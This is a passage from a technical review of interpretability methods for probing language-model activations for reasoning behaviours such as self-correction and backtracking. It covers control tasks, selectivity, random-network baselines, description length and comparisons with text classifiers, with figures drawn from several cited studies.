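Labels on a model's own reasoning come closer to capturing behaviours such as reconsidering and checking. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) asked whether training models to reason at length encourages the behaviours that go with right answers. They used GPT-4o to label 15,282 outputs from 15 open-weight models for nine behaviours, including self-correction (revising or correcting an earlier step or claim). GPT-4o was given the question, the right answer and the whole output, and labelled each behaviour as present or absent in the trace as a whole. Its labels for self-correction agreed moderately to well with those of three other language models (κ between 0.53 and 0.82).

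In an appendix, Nyandwi and colleagues trained linear probes on two versions of Qwen3-4B, a "thinking" version trained to reason at length and an "instruct" version trained to follow instructions. They fed about 2,000 saved traces back through each model and recorded activations at layer 35 of 36. They represented each trace in five ways: the activation a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, the activation at the last token, and the average over all tokens. For each behaviour, they report the best of the five AUROCs.

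They also kept all the traces for a question together, so that no probe was tested on a question it had seen in training. Otherwise a probe could have learned to recognise particular questions that tend to lead to self-correction. It could still learn to recognise hard questions in general, if models correct themselves more often on those.

| Behaviour | Thinking: all traces | Thinking: right answer | Thinking: wrong answer | Instruct: all traces | Instruct: right answer | Instruct: wrong answer |
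|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 0.727 | 0.755 | 0.582 | 0.807 | 0.842 | 0.693 |
| Hypothesis testing | 0.641 | 0.655 | 0.561 | 0.750 | 0.748 | 0.759 |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | 0.709 | 0.723 | 0.598 | 0.873 | 0.844 | 0.731 |
| Confidence calibration | 0.775 | 0.771 | too few | 0.849 | 0.889 | too few |
| Number of traces | 1,989 | 1,751 | 238 | 1,999 | 1,694 | 305 |

The "right answer" and "wrong answer" columns cover only traces that ended that way, which helps show whether a probe is detecting correctness. Confidence calibration means that the model's expressed certainty matches the strength of its reasoning. Across all the text-only models, 99.6% of traces with this label had the right answer, compared with 20.0% of those without it. A probe that detected only correctness would therefore score well across all traces but about 0.5 among those with the right answer.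 The probes scored 0.771 and 0.889 among those traces, so they respond to something else as well.

The self-correction probes pass the same test, scoring 0.755 and 0.842 among traces with the right answer. Among the thinking model's traces with wrong answers, the score falls to 0.582, and choosing the best of five scores inflates that figure. If the activations contained no information and the five scores were independent, the best would still average about 0.54 on 238 traces split evenly between the two labels. The evidence that probes can decode self-correction from this model's failed attempts is therefore weak.

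Nyandwi and colleagues take the results as evidence that their labels match something inside the model rather than "arbitrary surface labels". But a probe could reach these scores using surface features such as wording or trace length. The paper lists "wait", "actually" and "let's start over" as typical of self-correction, and a longer trace has more room for a correction. It doesn't compare the probes with a classifier based on these features. Layer 35 is also the second-to-last layer, where activations may mostly reflect which token comes next.

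They also report that, among the thinking model's wrong answers, behaviours more strongly associated with correctness tended to be easier to decode, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (p = 0.014). This correlation covers only seven behaviours and was the only one of six with a p-value below 0.05. The corresponding correlation for the instruct model was −0.71.

These probes predict a label for self-correction from activations on new questions, and not only because the activations predict correctness. This is some evidence that the probes are specific to self-correction, but the study doesn't rule out words, length or difficulty as explanations, and it doesn't test whether the model uses the directions the probes found. Each label covers a whole trace, so a probe trained on these labels may not be able to tell where the model corrects itself.

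### Knowing an answer is right is different from checking it

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict whether a model's intermediate answers were correct, although they describe the work as probing for self-verification. They split traces wherever the model wrote words such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively", and merged the pieces so that each contained an intermediate answer. Another language model labelled each answer by comparing it with the true one. The probe's input was the last layer's activation at the end of each piece. They allowed the probe a hidden layer, but selected a purely linear probe for 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

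For an 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.84 on MATH (competition problems), 0.82 on GSM8K (school problems) and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on MATH but only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was above 0.9 on a harder mathematics competition, but that test had only 25 problems and 104 intermediate answers.

The probe could also predict whether an answer would be right before the model reached it. On MATH, its accuracy peaked at 79% and was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning. These figures are hard to interpret because about 77% of the intermediate answers in the training data were correct, so a probe that always predicted "correct" would do about as well as the peak if the test data were similar.

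A probe can also predict correctness just by detecting how hard a problem is. Suppose that half of the intermediate answers come from easy problems, where 90% are right, and half from hard ones, where 40% are right. A probe that only distinguished easy problems from hard ones would have an AUROC of 0.77. Ruling this out would require comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem. The activation may also encode whether the model is about to stop reasoning. Most pieces of a trace come just before a word like "wait", but the last comes just before the model stops. This would help the probe if the last answer in a trace is right more often than earlier ones.

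Even so, the probe was useful for deciding when to stop the model. Zhang and colleagues stopped the 8-billion-parameter model as soon as the probe gave an answer at least an 85% chance of being right. This saved about 24% of the tokens, and accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. Another version of the probe method reached 87.4%, while stopping after a fixed number of answers reached about 82.5% with a similar number of tokens.

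The researchers conclude that the models encode whether their answers are correct but don't make full use of this information, since they keep reasoning after the probe gives a confident prediction. This is plausible, but it gives no reason to think the probe detects checking. A model can get an answer right without checking it, or check a wrong answer and keep it. The study shows that activations predict correctness, which makes such probes useful for predicting errors.

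Researchers can choose labels that are closer to what a model uses. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) labels each activation by whether copying it from a reasoning trace into a run without reasoning produces the right answer. This worked for 17% of activations in one model and 28% in another. The labels describe a causal effect, but a probe that predicts them may still rely on something that is only correlated with that effect.

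Stronger evidence about checking comes from disabling parts of a model. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a single number puzzle, after which it wrote out its reasoning in a very regular way. They found that disabling as few as three attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, could stop the model from verifying its answers. They also report finding similar components in a general reasoning model.

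### Decoding the final answer before the trace ends

Boppana and colleagues decoded the answers of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) while the models were still reasoning. Both are much larger than the models in most probing studies. At each point in a reasoning trace, the probe predicted which of four options the model would eventually choose, whether or not that option was correct.

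A linear probe on one token's activation predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU-Redux with only 32% accuracy, where guessing gives about 28%. MMLU-Redux is a set of questions on 57 subjects that mostly test recall. An "attention probe" reached 88%. It gives every token so far a weight that depends on its activation, then predicts the answer from the weighted combination of activations. The difference suggests that the answer is easy to decode at some tokens but not others.

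The attention probe is more flexible than a linear one, so it might compute the answer itself. To test this, Boppana and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and its accuracy was 28%. But random labels contain no pattern that carries over to new questions, so any probe would have low accuracy on this test, however much computation it could do.

On the recall questions, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer long before a language model reading the trace did. The researchers had told that model not to solve the question, and to give no prediction unless the text favoured an option. This is a sensible way to find out when the trace reveals the answer, but a model allowed to solve the questions could often have guessed DeepSeek-R1's answer from the question alone, and might have done as well as the probe.

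The study also compared the probe's output with steps of backtracking, reconsidering and sudden realisation in the text. Another language model marked these steps, with instructions that listed "Wait" and "Actually" as signs of backtracking and "Hmm" as a sign of reconsidering. In the abstract, Boppana and colleagues write that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but their counts show a weaker pattern. DeepSeek-R1 produced 20 of these steps per 1,000 in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, compared with 45 per 1,000 in other traces. Hard questions could explain this difference, since they may make a model both less certain and more likely to reconsider.

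Sometimes the text and the probe's prediction do change together. When asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At step 38 the model wrote that the versions differ and corrected its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too.

Across many traces, though, large changes in the probe's prediction weren't consistently followed by reconsidering. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large change as in other stretches of ten steps, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-OSS also reconsidered more often after such changes on the recall questions (59% of the time against 35%), but less often on the science questions. The results varied substantially with how many steps the researchers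 counted and how large a change they required. The probe predicts the model's final answer, but a sudden change in its prediction isn't yet a reliable sign that the model is reconsidering at that point in the text.

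## Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe with enough weights and examples can reach a high score partly by learning which labels usually go with which words, since activations make it easy to tell which word a token is. To estimate how much of a score this could explain, researchers train the same probe on meaningless labels, or on activations from a network with random weights.

### Random labels that follow a rule

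*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks for probes of grammar. Its main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 labels, such as singular noun or adverb. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew one random label for each word in the vocabulary. If they drew "adverb" for "dog", every "dog" in the training and test sentences had that label, whatever its role in the sentence.

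These labels have nothing to do with grammar, but a probe can still learn them by identifying the word from its activation and memorising the label for that word. Accuracy on the control task therefore measures how well the probe can memorise labels word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on about 40,000 sentences, using the first layer of an early language model called ELMo.

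| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units could memorise an arbitrary label for most words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo's activations separate the parts of speech. Even the linear probe learned 71.2% of the control labels, so using a linear probe doesn't prevent memorisation.

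The more flexible probe often mislabelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe picked up signs of a plural and signs of a name separately, then combined them itself. A flexible probe for reconsidering might likewise combine signs of doubt and signs of repetition that the language model never combines.

### Why shuffled labels are a weaker test

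Control labels need to be random but consistent, so that a word gets the same label every time it appears. If a researcher shuffles the labels across examples instead, "dog" may be labelled an adverb in one sentence and a verb in the next. Nothing the probe learns in training then helps on the test sentences, so even a probe that could memorise the whole vocabulary will score at chance. Shuffling still shows how high a score luck can produce, which is useful, for example, when a researcher reports the best of several layers on a small test set.

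*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows how easily a probe can beat shuffled labels. Its probes identified which of ten emotions a description expressed.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Probe on the initial word vectors | 54.5 |
| Classifier using word frequencies | 54.6 |
| Best linear probe | 63.6 |

The best probe beats the shuffled-label control by 53 points but beats a classifier that uses only word frequencies by 9. The shuffled-label result alone could easily suggest that the model's layers account for almost all of the probe's performance.

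Shuffled labels remain a common control. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 models to sort the evidence available to a model into three classes. Accuracy was between 69% and 91% with real labels and about 33% with shuffled ones. This gap shows that the probes depend on meaningful labels, as the paper says, but a probe that relied on the length of the evidence or on a few telling words would show the same gap if those features correlated with the real labels. The random-label test that Boppana and colleagues ran on their attention probe has the same weakness.

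### A control task for backtracking

A researcher could adapt the control task to reasoning traces by tossing a coin to give each sentence opener a fixed label, "yes" or "no". An opener is the first word or two of a sentence, where cue words such as "wait" often appear. Every sentence takes the label of its opener, so if "Wait" gets "no", all sentences that open with "Wait" are labelled "no", whatever the model does in them. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these labels. A fair coin works better than matching the true rate of the behaviour, because if only 2% of sentences backtrack, a matched control might give "yes" to just one or two openers, a rule almost any probe could learn.

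In this invented example, two probes detect backtracking equally well but differ on the control task:

| | AUROC, backtracking | AUROC, random opener labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Probe B | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Probe A can learn almost any list of openers and labels, so its score of 0.92 may come from memorising that "wait" and "hmm" are labelled as backtracking and "so" isn't. Because Probe B memorises such lists poorly, the backtracking labels must follow a pattern that it can learn more easily than an arbitrary list.

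A probe that detects only one word could still produce that pattern. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 sentences backtrack, and that "Wait" opens 170 of these and 98 of the other 9,800. A probe that responds only to "Wait" flags 85% of the backtracking sentences and 1% of the others, which gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.85 − 0.01)/2 = 0.92. On the control task, a probe that can respond to only one opener does best by responding to the most common one. Suppose that this opener was labelled "yes" and begins 500 of the 5,000 sentences with that label. The probe then flags 10% of the "yes" sentences and none of the others, for an AUROC of 0.55. These are the same scores as probe B's, although the backtracking probe detects only the word "Wait".

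Selectivity measures what a probe can memorise. It does not rule out that the probe relies on a cue correlated with the behaviour, because such a cue predicts the real labels but not the control labels. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity shows that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", since the representation in the example above encodes only a word.

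Low selectivity is also easy to misread. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports selectivity throughout the training of two small models. For two properties of sentence structure, it rose steadily but was negative at every point measured. Those properties depend on a word's context, while the control labels depend only on the word itself, which is easier to read from the activations than its context. Similarly, a probe for real checking, which depends on what came earlier in the reasoning trace, could have lower selectivity than a probe for the word "wait".

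Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to choosing probes by selectivity. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising is part of knowing a language. They argue from information theory that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find.

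### Controls for position in a trace

A control is useful only if it preserves the shortcut that a probe might be using. One such shortcut in reasoning traces is position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026) labels each activation by whether copying it leads to the right answer. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in a trace, so a probe could score well just by estimating how far into the trace an activation occurs.

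The researchers compared their linear probes with two controls. The origin control gives all activations at the same position one fixed random label, so a probe can learn it only by working out the position. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The success rate at each position stays the same, but it becomes random which questions' activations count as successes. These are the averages over 25 tasks:

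| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| AUROC, within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The within-position control shows that success rates by position account for little of the probes' performance. Selectivity against this control was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task, although it was only 0.042 for Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the probe scored just 0.52.

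The probe could still be using other shortcuts. Shuffling labels between questions removes any link between the labels and difficulty, so a probe that recognised easy questions would beat this control if copying activations from those questions works more often. A probe that recognised particular tokens, such as equals signs, would also beat it if copying those tokens' activations tends to work. Shuffling labels within each trace would test for the difficulty shortcut, because it would preserve each question's success rate.

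These labels don't describe a cognitive behaviour, but both controls would suit probes for backtracking or checking, since those behaviours may also be more common in some parts of a trace. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a related control that swaps whole sequences of labels between examples. On a task involving nested brackets, guessing from position alone gives 24.2% accuracy. The control probes' average stayed within 0.1 points of that, while the real probes reached 100%. For reasoning, this method would give each trace another trace's sequence of behaviour labels, which would preserve where behaviours tend to occur and how they cluster.

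### The control score also depends on the language model

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could learn the control task, because its labels are random. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this by running the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. If the control score depended only on the probe, it should have been about the same for both.

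They used a linear probe, a probe with hidden layers, and a learned prompt. The learned prompt is a series of trainable vectors placed before the text, and GPT-2 itself then predicts the label.

| Method | Trained: part of speech (%) | Trained: control (%) | Trained: selectivity | Random weights: part of speech (%) | Random weights: control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
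| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

All three control scores were much lower with random weights, so the scores depend on the language model as well as the probe. The two tests also support different conclusions about the learned prompt. It has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, which suggests that it memorises most. But on the model with random weights, its accuracy is barely higher than that of always guessing the most common part of speech (12.6%), which suggests that it learns little on its own.

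Selectivity is harder to interpret when comparing layers or models than when comparing different probes on the same activations. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe there relies on them less. For a backtracking probe, a rise in selectivity from one layer to the next could mean only that sentence openers are harder to identify from the later layer.

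### Measuring the effort a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine two people who both have the activations, but only one has the labels, and calculate how many bits that person must send for the other to recover every label. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at p = 0.9.

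The total must also include the cost of the probe. One way to do this, called online coding, is to send the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without a probe. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue until they have covered all the data:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

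Here t₁ is the number of examples in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability given by a probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns quickly produces a short code.

Suppose half of 1,000 sentences backtrack. Sending the labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If a probe learns the pattern from the first 100 sentences and then gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If a second probe ends up equally accurate but needs 500 sentences to get there, its total is about 576 bits.

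Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a two-hidden-layer probe. On ELMo's initial word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the control task than on real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%), so selectivity was negative. But the control labels took 302,000 bits to encode and the real labels only 173,000. Of the ten versions of the probe they tried on these vectors, eight were more accurate on the control task, but the real labels had the shorter code with all ten.

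Description length therefore distinguishes a real pattern from a memorised list without requiring researchers to find the right size of probe. Like selectivity, though, it does not show whether a probe detects a cognitive behaviour or only a word associated with it. A rule such as "wait means backtracking" is simple and quick to learn, so labels that closely follow the word would have a very short code.

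### What probes find in untrained networks

The other kind of baseline keeps the real labels but replaces the language model with a network of the same design with random weights. This network hasn't learned any grammar or reasoning, so a probe that succeeds on it must be using information in the text or learning the task itself.

Probes often do surprisingly well on untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe on the result identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's upper layers with random ones. Their probe's accuracy was 91.3% on the word vectors alone, 95.7% after a random layer and 97.8% after the corresponding trained layer. Random layers can help because they mix information about neighbouring words into each word's vector.

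A probe can also work with random word vectors, as long as each word always has the same vector. It can learn which vectors go with which label, and the average of the vectors in a sentence works like a compressed word count. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for meaningful features in individual dimensions of activations, reports scores of 0.60 to 0.68 for random versions of three models and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained versions. It attributes the random models' scores above 0.5 to similarities between word vectors that remain after the random layers.

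### Dead salmons

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing many places at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the internals of AI models is open to similar errors.

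Its opening example uses BERT, an early language model, with completely random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations for each sentence, and looked for correlations with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Several components of the activations appeared to correlate with sentiment, and a simple probe predicted it better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove the correlations. But a probe's success on a larger set of sentences may well be real, because the activations still carry information about the words.

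To deal with this, the paper proposes testing a probe's score against the scores of probes trained on many random versions of the same network:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

B is the number of random networks. If 3 out of 100 match or beat the trained network, p = 4/101, or about 0.04.

The researchers applied the test to BERT by comparing it with 100 random versions of the model. Probes for sentiment, trained and tested on 1,000 sentences, did much better than chance at every layer of the trained model. But the trained model's score was not significantly higher than the random networks' scores at any layer, although its advantage grew in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test.

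A third experiment tested whether a model with 160 million parameters encodes where places are. This time the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. This fell to about 38% after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained layers. By its final layers, the trained model clearly outperformed the random ones, but much of the geographical information was already in the word vectors.

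This test measures how much the trained layers add, so a layer can fail it and still contain the information. As the paper points out, parts of speech are easy to decode from the words themselves and remain so after random layers.

The paper also separates four ways in which an explanation of a model can fail, and each can affect a probe for backtracking:

1. Estimation error: the result depends on chance, such as which examples the researcher used, or on picking the best of many results without correcting for it.
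2. Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly. For instance, no linear probe will work well if the model doesn't encode backtracking along a single direction.
3. Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well. If "wait" and backtracking always occur together in the data, a probe for the word and a probe for the behaviour will have identical scores.
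4. Mismatch between measurement and claim: a researcher measures whether a property can be decoded and reports that the model computes or uses it.

Standard statistics can deal with estimation error, and the paper argues that comparisons with random networks address much of the mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed. It considers non-identifiability the deepest of the four problems. Non-identifiability is also the most relevant problem for behaviour probes, and comparisons with random networks do little to solve it.

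### What a random network can rule out

If a probe for backtracking scores 0.92 on a trained model and 0.90 on versions of it with random weights, the score is almost no evidence that training gave the model a representation of backtracking. The probe may be using only the words in the text. An untrained network can't write a sensible reasoning trace, so the researcher would have to feed it traces that the trained model had already written.

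If a probe does much better on a trained model than on an untrained copy, it relies on something the model learned. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports such a gap for four kinds of probe trained to separate true from false statements about animals. All four had an AUROC of 1.0 on Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy with random weights. Whether such a statement is true depends on how its words fit together, which a random network doesn't represent in a form that these probes can read. However, trained models also learn which words usually appear together, so the comparison doesn't show whether the probes found a direction for truth or one for familiar combinations of words.

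A probe for reasoning behaviour can beat an untrained-network baseline without detecting the behaviour itself. A probe on tokens shortly before backtracking, like those Ward and colleagues used, may detect only that "wait" is coming. It would still beat the baseline by a wide margin, because an untrained network can't predict the word. A probe that detected difficulty or topic would too, if the model had to learn to recognise it. Chulo and Joshi's probes would probably also beat this baseline easily, because their added phrase prompts a trained model to name the behaviour in the story.

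Random networks are most useful for exposing probes that depend on individual words. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained and random models using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many directions without using labels. They had a language model describe what each direction responded to, then scored how well the descriptions fitted. The scores were often similar for trained and random models. However, directions in random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while those in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, which suggests that they had become more abstract.

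## Comparing probes with the text itself

Even if a probe does far better on a trained model than on an untrained copy, a classifier that reads only the trace might label it just as well. Information theory limits what we can conclude from comparing the probe with this classifier.

### Activations hold no more information than the text

When a fixed model reads a given text, the text determines every activation. The data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, states that processing data can't add information about anything else. For a label Y, a text S and the activations R that the model computes from it:

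I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; S)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Pimentel and colleagues showed that the two sides are equal if no two texts produce the same activations, because one could then work back from the activations to the text. They assumed this condition holds. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved it for standard language models, except in cases that have zero probability under ordinary training. They also found no two texts that shared an activation in billions of comparisons on six models, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text from one layer's activations.

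A probe for backtracking can therefore find only what the text already determines. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model.

Real probes can miss information that is present, though, as their own experiments show. BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as a plain word vector does. Yet in six of eleven languages, their probes extracted less from BERT than from the word vectors. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT, compared with 0.23 with the word vectors. The probes had too little training data to extract all the information in BERT's activations.

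Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, drew a different conclusion from the same inequality. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the decrypted version, since someone with unlimited computing power could break the code. The decrypted version is still far more useful, and a language model may do similar work on a text. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this precise by measuring information relative to a family of classifiers V:

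I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

H_V(Y | R) is the average uncertainty, in bits per label, that remains when the best classifier in V is given R, and H_V(Y) is the average uncertainty when the best classifier is given no input. If V includes every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V includes only linear classifiers, computation can increase I_V, for example by decrypting R.

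When a probe beats a text classifier, the label is easier for that probe to extract from activations than for that classifier to extract from text, and a different probe or classifier could change the result.

### Weak and strong text classifiers

Suppose a probe for backtracking has an AUROC of 0.90, and a classifier that counts words scores 0.75 on the same sentences. Word counts alone then don't explain the probe's score. But if a strong language model that reads the whole trace scores 0.97, backtracking can be detected from the text alone. A researcher who reported only the comparison with word counts might wrongly conclude that the activations reveal something that isn't in the text.

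*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) includes both kinds of comparison. An 8-billion-parameter model worked as an agent on files that could be locked or unlocked, and probes predicted whether a file was locked with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.79. A classifier using TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones, reached 0.77, a difference within the margin of error. A simple program that replayed the agent's history recovered every label, so the text contained all the information needed to tell whether a file was locked.

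Language models assign most behaviour labels from the text of the trace, so a very strong text classifier for those labels already exists. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, probes predicted GPT-5's labels for eight operations, such as deduction or recalling a formula, better than word counts did in all three models tested. But GPT-5 would presumably reproduce most of its own labels from the same text, so the probes are unlikely to outperform it. Comparing probes with a strong text classifier is more informative when the labels don't come from the text, such as labels for whether the model's answer changed.

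Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting every probe score alongside a floor, which is what a simple classifier gets from the text, and a ceiling, which is the best possible score. The probe's share of the gap is then

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg used n-grams (short sequences of characters or words) to calculate floors for several well-known probes. These included the user-attribute probes that Chulo and Joshi's method came from.

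| Label | Measure | Text classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning operation, Qwen3-8B (*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*) | AUROC | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| State of a lock, Qwen3-8B (*Computation, Not Memory*) | balanced accuracy | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| User's age, gender, education or status (Garg) | accuracy | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Truth of a translation, after training on number comparisons (Garg) | accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 |

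The text classifier's scores make the user-attribute probes' results less impressive. As Garg points out, the conversations were written to reveal these attributes, so the scores can't show whether the model represents them. The truth probes pass a harder test, in which what is learned from number comparisons has to carry over to judging translations. The text classifier scored 0.97–0.99 on the number comparisons, but what it learned there was useless for judging translations. On translations, the probe closed 94% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score.

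The probe and the text classifier should also have the same text as input. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes barely beat a TF-IDF classifier before the model reasoned and clearly beat it afterwards. *Why2Speak* concludes that information about the decision becomes represented during reasoning and can't be recovered from the prompt alone. But its text classifier was given only the prompt, while the later probes could also use everything the model had written since. A text classifier given the reasoning too might have improved just as much.

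Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can also hide what activations add. Suppose 100 sentences backtrack, 60 with the word "wait" and 40 without it. A cue-word classifier finds only the 60, and a probe finds only the 40, with no false alarms from either. The probe looks 20 points worse, even though the two together find all 100. Hewitt and colleagues therefore compare a classifier given both the baseline and the activations with one given only the baseline. They used this method to test an earlier suspicion that ELMo's second layer looks worse at parts of speech because words are harder to identify from it. With simple subtraction, the layers' advantage over word vectors fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second. With the combined method, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20.

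### Which steps of a trace matter

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) compared probes with the text in an unusually wide range of ways. Their label marks whether a model needs a particular reasoning step to reach the right answer, not whether the step shows a cognitive behaviour, so it doesn't depend on how anyone describes the step.

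They used five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters on mathematics problems that the models solved correctly. They first cut each trace at the earliest point from which the model could answer correctly in at least four of five attempts. They then discarded steps with little influence on the answer and labelled them "removable". They estimated this influence with gradients, which measure how much small changes to one step affect the probabilities of later ones. Next they tried deleting the remaining steps one at a time, and labelled a step "important" if the model needed it.

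The main probe was a network with one hidden layer, which used activations from every layer of the model, averaged over the tokens in a step. These are the accuracies on HARP, a set of competition problems, where guessing gives 50%:

| Classifier | Accuracy across the five models (%) |
|---|---|
| Main probe | 80–83 |
| Linear probe on the same activations | 75–80 |
| Main probe's design, with the model reading only the step itself | 57–73 |
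| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text | at most about 60 |

TF-IDF, sentence embeddings and ModernBERT (a small language model that the researchers trained for the task) also did worse than the main probe.

Nikankin and colleagues then tested surface features directly. For each step, they recorded its position, length, numbers, arithmetic symbols, similarity to the problem, and redundancy (average similarity to earlier steps). They also searched for five categories of phrase, including a "verification" category that contained "wait", "double-check" and "let me check". No single feature correlated strongly with the probe's predictions. A linear regression on all the features did better than guessing but substantially worse than the probe.

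This is good evidence that the probe doesn't rely only on position, length or cue words. The regression was a simpler classifier than the probe, which could explain part of the gap, but the TF-IDF classifier used the same kind of network as the probe and still did worse. Gemini's low score is weaker evidence because it got a definition of "removable" but no labelled examples, while the probe trained on up to tens of thousands of steps.

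The researchers also split the data by step, so steps from one trace could appear in both training and testing. Some traces had far more removable steps than others, so a probe could have improved its predictions by identifying which problem a step came from. That would be easier with activations computed from the full context than with the text of the step alone.

Another experiment by Nikankin and colleagues suggests that the text was enough to predict the labels after all. They fed one model's traces through a different model and trained probes on the second model's activations. These probes predicted the first model's labels about as well as probes on its own activations did. The researchers take this as a sign that importance is a universal concept. The second model received only the text, so its probes are also a text classifier that matches the original probes. The original probes'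 advantage over TF-IDF and Gemini therefore doesn't come from information available only to the model that did the reasoning.

The study is less informative about checking, because the researchers intentionally removed much of the later verification by cutting each trace at the point where the model could already answer. The remaining steps show that a cue word such as "Wait" reveals little about whether a step is important. The step "Wait sign: -4xy?" was removable, but another that began with "Wait" and confirmed that 8² + 15² = 17² was important, and the probe misclassified it.

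### Removing the words that give a behaviour away

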